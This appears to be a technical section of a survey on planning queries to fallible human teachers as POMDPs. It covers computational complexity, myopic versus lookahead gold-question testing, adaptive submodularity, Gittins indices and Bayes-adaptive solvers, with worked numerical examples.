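### What remains when the hidden state never changes

The general theorems cover POMDPs in which actions can change the hidden state. The queries in a hidden utility bandit and the yes-or-no questions in TurKontrol only give information about that state. Dai and colleagues call TurKontrol's yes-or-no problem a "purely sensing-POMDP".

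Planning with a fixed hidden state is a special case of the general problem, so it can't be harder, and it still needs only polynomial memory if the horizon is shorter than the number of states. It may be easier. Planning without observations, for instance, is NP-complete in general but trivial if the state is fixed, because the planner can calculate which action has the highest expected reward and repeat it. The undecidability proof also doesn't carry over directly. Madani and colleagues adapted it from a result about probabilistic finite automata, which move at random between states as they read a string, and a model whose state never changes can't reproduce those moves.

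The fixed-state problem is still hard. Hyafil and Rivest proved in 1976 that it is NP-complete to find the scheme of yes-or-no tests that identifies an unknown object in the fewest tests on average. Their problem is a fixed-state problem in which every answer is correct. Planning with fallible teachers includes it as a special case, so it is at least as hard.

In the conference example, the possibilities multiply quickly. Each of the three conferences can produce three types of paper, which makes 9 possible results. Each of the three professors can compare three pairs of types and give either of two replies to each, which makes 18 more. The tree of possible futures therefore has 27 branches at each step and $27^5$, or 14.3 million, at a depth of five. If the system could only ask "a professor", without choosing or knowing which one, there would be 15 branches per step and 759,375 at the same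 depth. Freedman and colleagues point out that this version takes less computation, but it earned less in their experiment.

A fixed state offers one real saving, because the order of the observations doesn't matter. The belief after "ICLR produced a Theory paper, then Professor 3 preferred Application to Benchmark" is the same as if these had happened the other way round. A planner can therefore merge all the paths that contain the same observations:

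| Steps ahead | Paths | Most beliefs the planner must distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.3 million | 169,911 |
| 10 | 206 trillion | 254 million |
| 1,000 | about $10^{1431}$ | about $10^{51}$ |

The last column grows as a polynomial in the number of steps, but the polynomial's degree is 26, one less than the number of branches. Merging allows planning a few steps further ahead, but an exact plan for the full 1,000 steps would still be infeasible.

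Unknown competence enlarges the state space without adding branches to the tree. If each professor's $\beta$ could take five values, there would be $5^3 = 125$ combinations, and the 9.3 million states in the earlier illustration would become 1.16 billion. The number of branches would stay at 27 because the professors' possible replies would be the same.

Storing the belief is much easier than this figure suggests. If the learner's initial beliefs about the scores, the conferences and the professors are independent, it can keep a separate belief about each conference, because a paper is evidence only about the conference that produced it. The replies link the scores to the professors' $\beta$ values, but for any given set of scores, each professor's replies are evidence only about that professor. The learner therefore needs a probability for each of the 1,000 sets of scores, 15 probabilities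 about the professors for each set, and 63 for the conferences. These numbers, about 16,000 in total, represent the belief exactly. This method fails as the number of items grows, because 20 items with ten possible scores each have $10^{20}$ sets of scores.

### Why looking one step ahead can fail

A learner can avoid the tree by using a myopic rule, but then it may never begin a worthwhile test. Suppose it has 100 items to label and can get only one answer for each. A new teacher is equally likely to be an expert, who is right 90 percent of the time, or a guesser, who is right half the time. The learner also has another teacher it knows is right 75 percent of the time.

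It can first test the new teacher with gold questions, but it cannot learn anything more about the teacher afterward, because each item gets only one answer.

If $p$ is the probability that the new teacher is an expert, the expected number of correct labels is

$$V(p) = \max(75,\; 50 + 40p)$$

The first term is for the known teacher and the second is for the new one. They are equal at $p = 0.625$. The learner starts at $p = 0.5$, where it would use the known teacher and get 75 correct labels. A gold question helps only if its answer could change this choice.

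With one gold question, the new teacher passes with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70. Passing raises $p$ to 0.45/0.70 = 0.643, barely above the threshold. The new teacher is then expected to give 75.71 correct labels, 0.71 more than the known teacher. If the new teacher fails, the learner uses the known one, so the expected gain is 0.70 × 0.71 = 0.50 correct labels.

With two gold questions, the teacher passes both with probability 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.53. Passing raises $p$ to 0.405/0.53 = 0.764 and the expected number of correct labels from the new teacher to 80.57, so the gain is 0.53 × 5.57 = 2.95. With three, the teacher passes them all with probability 0.5 × 0.729 + 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.427. Passing then raises $p$ to 0.854 and the expected number of correct labels to 84.15, so the gain is 0.427 × 9.15 = 3.9. In these three tests, a teacher who fails any question is not worth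 using.

| Gold questions | Chance of passing them all | Gain in correct labels | Gain after paying 1 label per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 0.530 | 2.95 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.427 | 3.90 | 0.90 |

Suppose each question carries a penalty equal to the value of one correct label. The myopic rule then selects no questions, because the first one alone gives a net loss of half a label, even though asking two is worthwhile. The optimistic rule of Chen and colleagues, which uses the gain under the more favourable answer, also selects none. Even if the teacher passes, the first question gains only 0.71 of a label, which is less than the penalty.

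The learner can do better still by asking the questions one at a time and stopping at the first failure. A plan to ask up to three questions this way uses 1 + 0.70 + 0.53 = 2.23 labels on average and has a net gain of 1.68. The best possible plan sometimes asks a teacher another question after a failure, but that raises the net gain only to 1.73.

Looking two steps ahead is enough in this example, but no fixed number of steps is always enough. If only one new teacher in five is an expert, three passes in a row raise $p$ to just 0.593, so asking only three questions has no value. Four passes raise it to 0.724. With 1,000 items to label, a plan to ask up to four questions, stopping at the first failure, gains 7.2 correct labels on average, and asking the questions uses up the equivalent of 2.2. A planner that looks only three questions ahead would not find this plan.

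A simple remedy is to let the one-step rule compare tests of several questions as well as single questions. If "ask two gold questions" counts as one action, the rule finds it immediately. But the designer then has to decide which tests to offer, and the number of possible tests grows quickly once they can involve several teachers.

### When greedy choices carry a guarantee

Golovin and Krause identified a condition, called *adaptive submodularity*, under which choosing queries one step at a time has a performance guarantee. It requires diminishing returns, meaning that the expected gain from any given query never rises as the learner receives more answers. If this holds, and if extra answers never reduce the expected value, a greedy rule that makes a fixed number of queries achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 percent, of the expected value of the best adaptive plan with the same number.

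The gold-question example violates this condition. The first question is worth 0.50 of a label, but after a pass, the second is worth 3.50. Suppose the learner has a budget of two questions and could instead spend each on an option certain to add 0.6 of a label. A greedy learner would take the certain gain twice, for a total of 1.2, which is 41 percent of the 2.95 it could have had.

Information behaves differently from correct labels:

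| Gold question | Added correct labels | Added information about the teacher, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.147 |
| Second | 2.45 | 0.121 |
| Third | 0.96 | 0.101 |

The average information from a set of questions, calculated before the test begins, has diminishing returns whenever the answers are independent once the hidden state is fixed. A learner that must choose a batch of questions in advance can therefore choose greedily and expect at least 63 percent of the information in the best batch of that size.

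Once the learner can react to the answers, even information gain can violate diminishing returns. If the learner is 90 percent sure that a teacher is an expert, it expects to gain 0.06 bits from a gold question. If the teacher fails that question, the learner becomes less sure and expects to gain 0.14 bits from the next one.

The guarantee is also only as useful as the quantity the learner is trying to increase. Golovin and Krause proved that queries have diminishing returns when teachers never err and the learner measures how much probability each answer eliminates. But Bıyık and colleagues showed that with noisy teachers, the similar volume-removal rule gives its highest score to a pair of identical options. The 63 percent guarantee also doesn't account for the burden of asking, so the learner can't use it to decide when to stop.

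### When each teacher can have a separate score

In the 1970s, Gittins found an exact shortcut for the ordinary multi-armed bandit. The learner gives each arm a score, now called a *Gittins index*, which depends only on what that arm has produced, and always pulls the arm with the highest score. This policy is optimal when rewards are discounted over an infinite horizon, so the learner can analyze each arm separately instead of planning over all of them together.

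To see how this could apply to teachers, suppose a system gives each job to one of several translators and finds out immediately whether the translation was good. The index of a translator is the accuracy that a known alternative would need to have for the system to be indifferent between them. Take a new translator who is equally likely to be an expert or a guesser, as before, and a discount factor of 0.99. If the system keeps this translator until the first mistake, the average accuracy over that time, with later jobs discounted, is

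$$\frac{0.9 \times 9.17 + 0.5 \times 1.98}{9.17 + 1.98} = 0.83$$

Here 9.17 and 1.98 are the expected discounted numbers of jobs that an expert and a guesser would do before the system dropped them. The index is therefore at least 0.83, although the translator's next job has only a 0.70 probability of being good. The system should try this translator even if it already has someone who is right 82 percent of the time, which a myopic rule would never do.

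The shortcut works only if the arms are independent, meaning that pulling one does not change what the learner believes about the others. The arms are not independent in most of this field's systems. When two teachers answer the same question, the second reply changes the learner's opinion of the first teacher. In a hidden utility bandit, one reply about Application papers changes the expected value of every conference that publishes them. The translators are independent only because the system observes the quality of every job, which a learner with hidden rewards cannot do.

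### Searching part of the problem

If neither condition holds, the planner has to approximate. Sondik proved that the best achievable value in a finite-horizon POMDP is the highest of a finite number of linear functions of the belief, and one common approach relies on this property. The formula for $V(p)$ above is an example with two lines, one for each teacher. Planning further ahead adds more lines, and their number can grow exponentially.

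*Point-based* methods calculate the best plan only at a sample of beliefs and use the resulting lines everywhere else. Dai and colleagues note that the error is bounded for discrete problems. They solved the 22-state version of TurKontrol by running ZMDP, an existing POMDP package, for 300 seconds.

The text-improvement task has two continuous qualities in its hidden state, so three cruder planners were tried. The first evaluated every sequence of decisions up to a fixed length. The second summarised each belief by its mean and standard deviation, rounded these to a grid, and solved the result as an ordinary decision process with a visible state. The third searched over shortened histories of actions and replies without computing beliefs. It ran faster, but it could treat two histories as different even when they led to the same belief.

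Freedman and colleagues use tree search, which samples the tree instead of covering it. Even 10,000 simulations could reach fewer than one in a thousand of the 14.3 million branches at a depth of five, so the planner depends on trying the promising ones first. Guarantees for this kind of search hold only as the number of simulations approaches infinity, and even those are unproven for POMCPOW. Freedman and colleagues say a bound for a finite number of simulations is hard to obtain because the cost of information and the value of later actions depend on each other.

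### Putting the teachers' competence into the state

A *Bayes-adaptive POMDP* is the standard way to plan when some of the model's parameters, such as the teachers' accuracies, are unknown. Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022) explain in *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* that this method adds the learner's knowledge of these parameters to the state, usually as a list of counts. An optimal policy for the enlarged problem strikes the best balance between learning and acting, given the learner's initial beliefs.

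The counts let a planner foresee how much another answer would change its estimate of a teacher's accuracy. For the two teachers in the earlier example, who were right 3 times out of 4 and 75 times out of 100, one more mistake would lower the first estimate to 0.60 but the second only to 0.74. But if the learner doesn't know the right answer, it doesn't know which count to increase, so the counts become unknown too.

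Çelikok and colleagues apply the method to a machine that proposes actions to a person, who can accept or override them. The person may have biases, such as giving in to temptation when a doughnut shop is close. The machine starts with many possible models of the person and drops those that don't match what the person does. In simulations, it inferred the person's limitations and nudged the person towards better decisions.

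Two of their shortcuts would also suit a learner with several teachers. First, each simulation draws one model of the person and keeps it to the end, so the planner doesn't have to update the model inside the simulation. ATS already treats the utilities this way, and it could draw a set of $\beta$ values at the same time. This would add little work to each simulation, but the planner would need more simulations to cover the possibilities. Second, the planner can group models that predict the same behaviour. A professor with $\beta = 50$ and one with $\beta = 60$ would both answer almost every question about the three paper types correctly, so the planner doesn't need to distinguish them.

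The next table compares the planners by what they include and the size of the problems they solved.

| Planner | Hidden state | Chooses the teacher? | Teachers' competence | Solver | Size solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurKontrol, yes-or-no questions | Answer and difficulty | No | Learned from past votes; future workers treated as average | Point-based software | 22 states |
| LM-HOP, the office robot | The robot's location | Yes, through its route | Learned as running averages outside the state | Solves the POMDP again only when the data stop fitting | 5 states |
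| Barnett and colleagues' rule | Reward weights | Yes | Known | One step ahead | 3 weights, 21 teachers |
| ATS | Utilities and arm distributions | Yes | Known or estimated beforehand | Tree search (POMCPOW) | 3 items, 3 arms, 3 teachers |
| Dual active learning | Reward weights | Yes, with the question | Estimated beforehand | Greedy, in batches | 42,306 comparisons, 14 groups of annotators |
| Çelikok and colleagues' machine | The task and the person's model of it | No, there is one person | Learned as part of the state | Bayes-adaptive tree search | Small simulated worlds |

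The largest problem in the table has the shortest planning horizon. Dual active learning can handle thousands of comparisons because it does not account for what each answer would make possible later, so it would not select the first gold question in the example.

Work from 2026 has made larger problems more manageable mainly by simplifying the belief, as in Zhou and Biyik's greedy method, or by not using an explicit belief, as in Jiang and colleagues' robot. Freedman and colleagues suggest extending ATS with state abstraction, which groups similar states, but they have not tested it. A planner that groups teachers too coarsely could lose the differences in competence that make choosing between them worthwhile.
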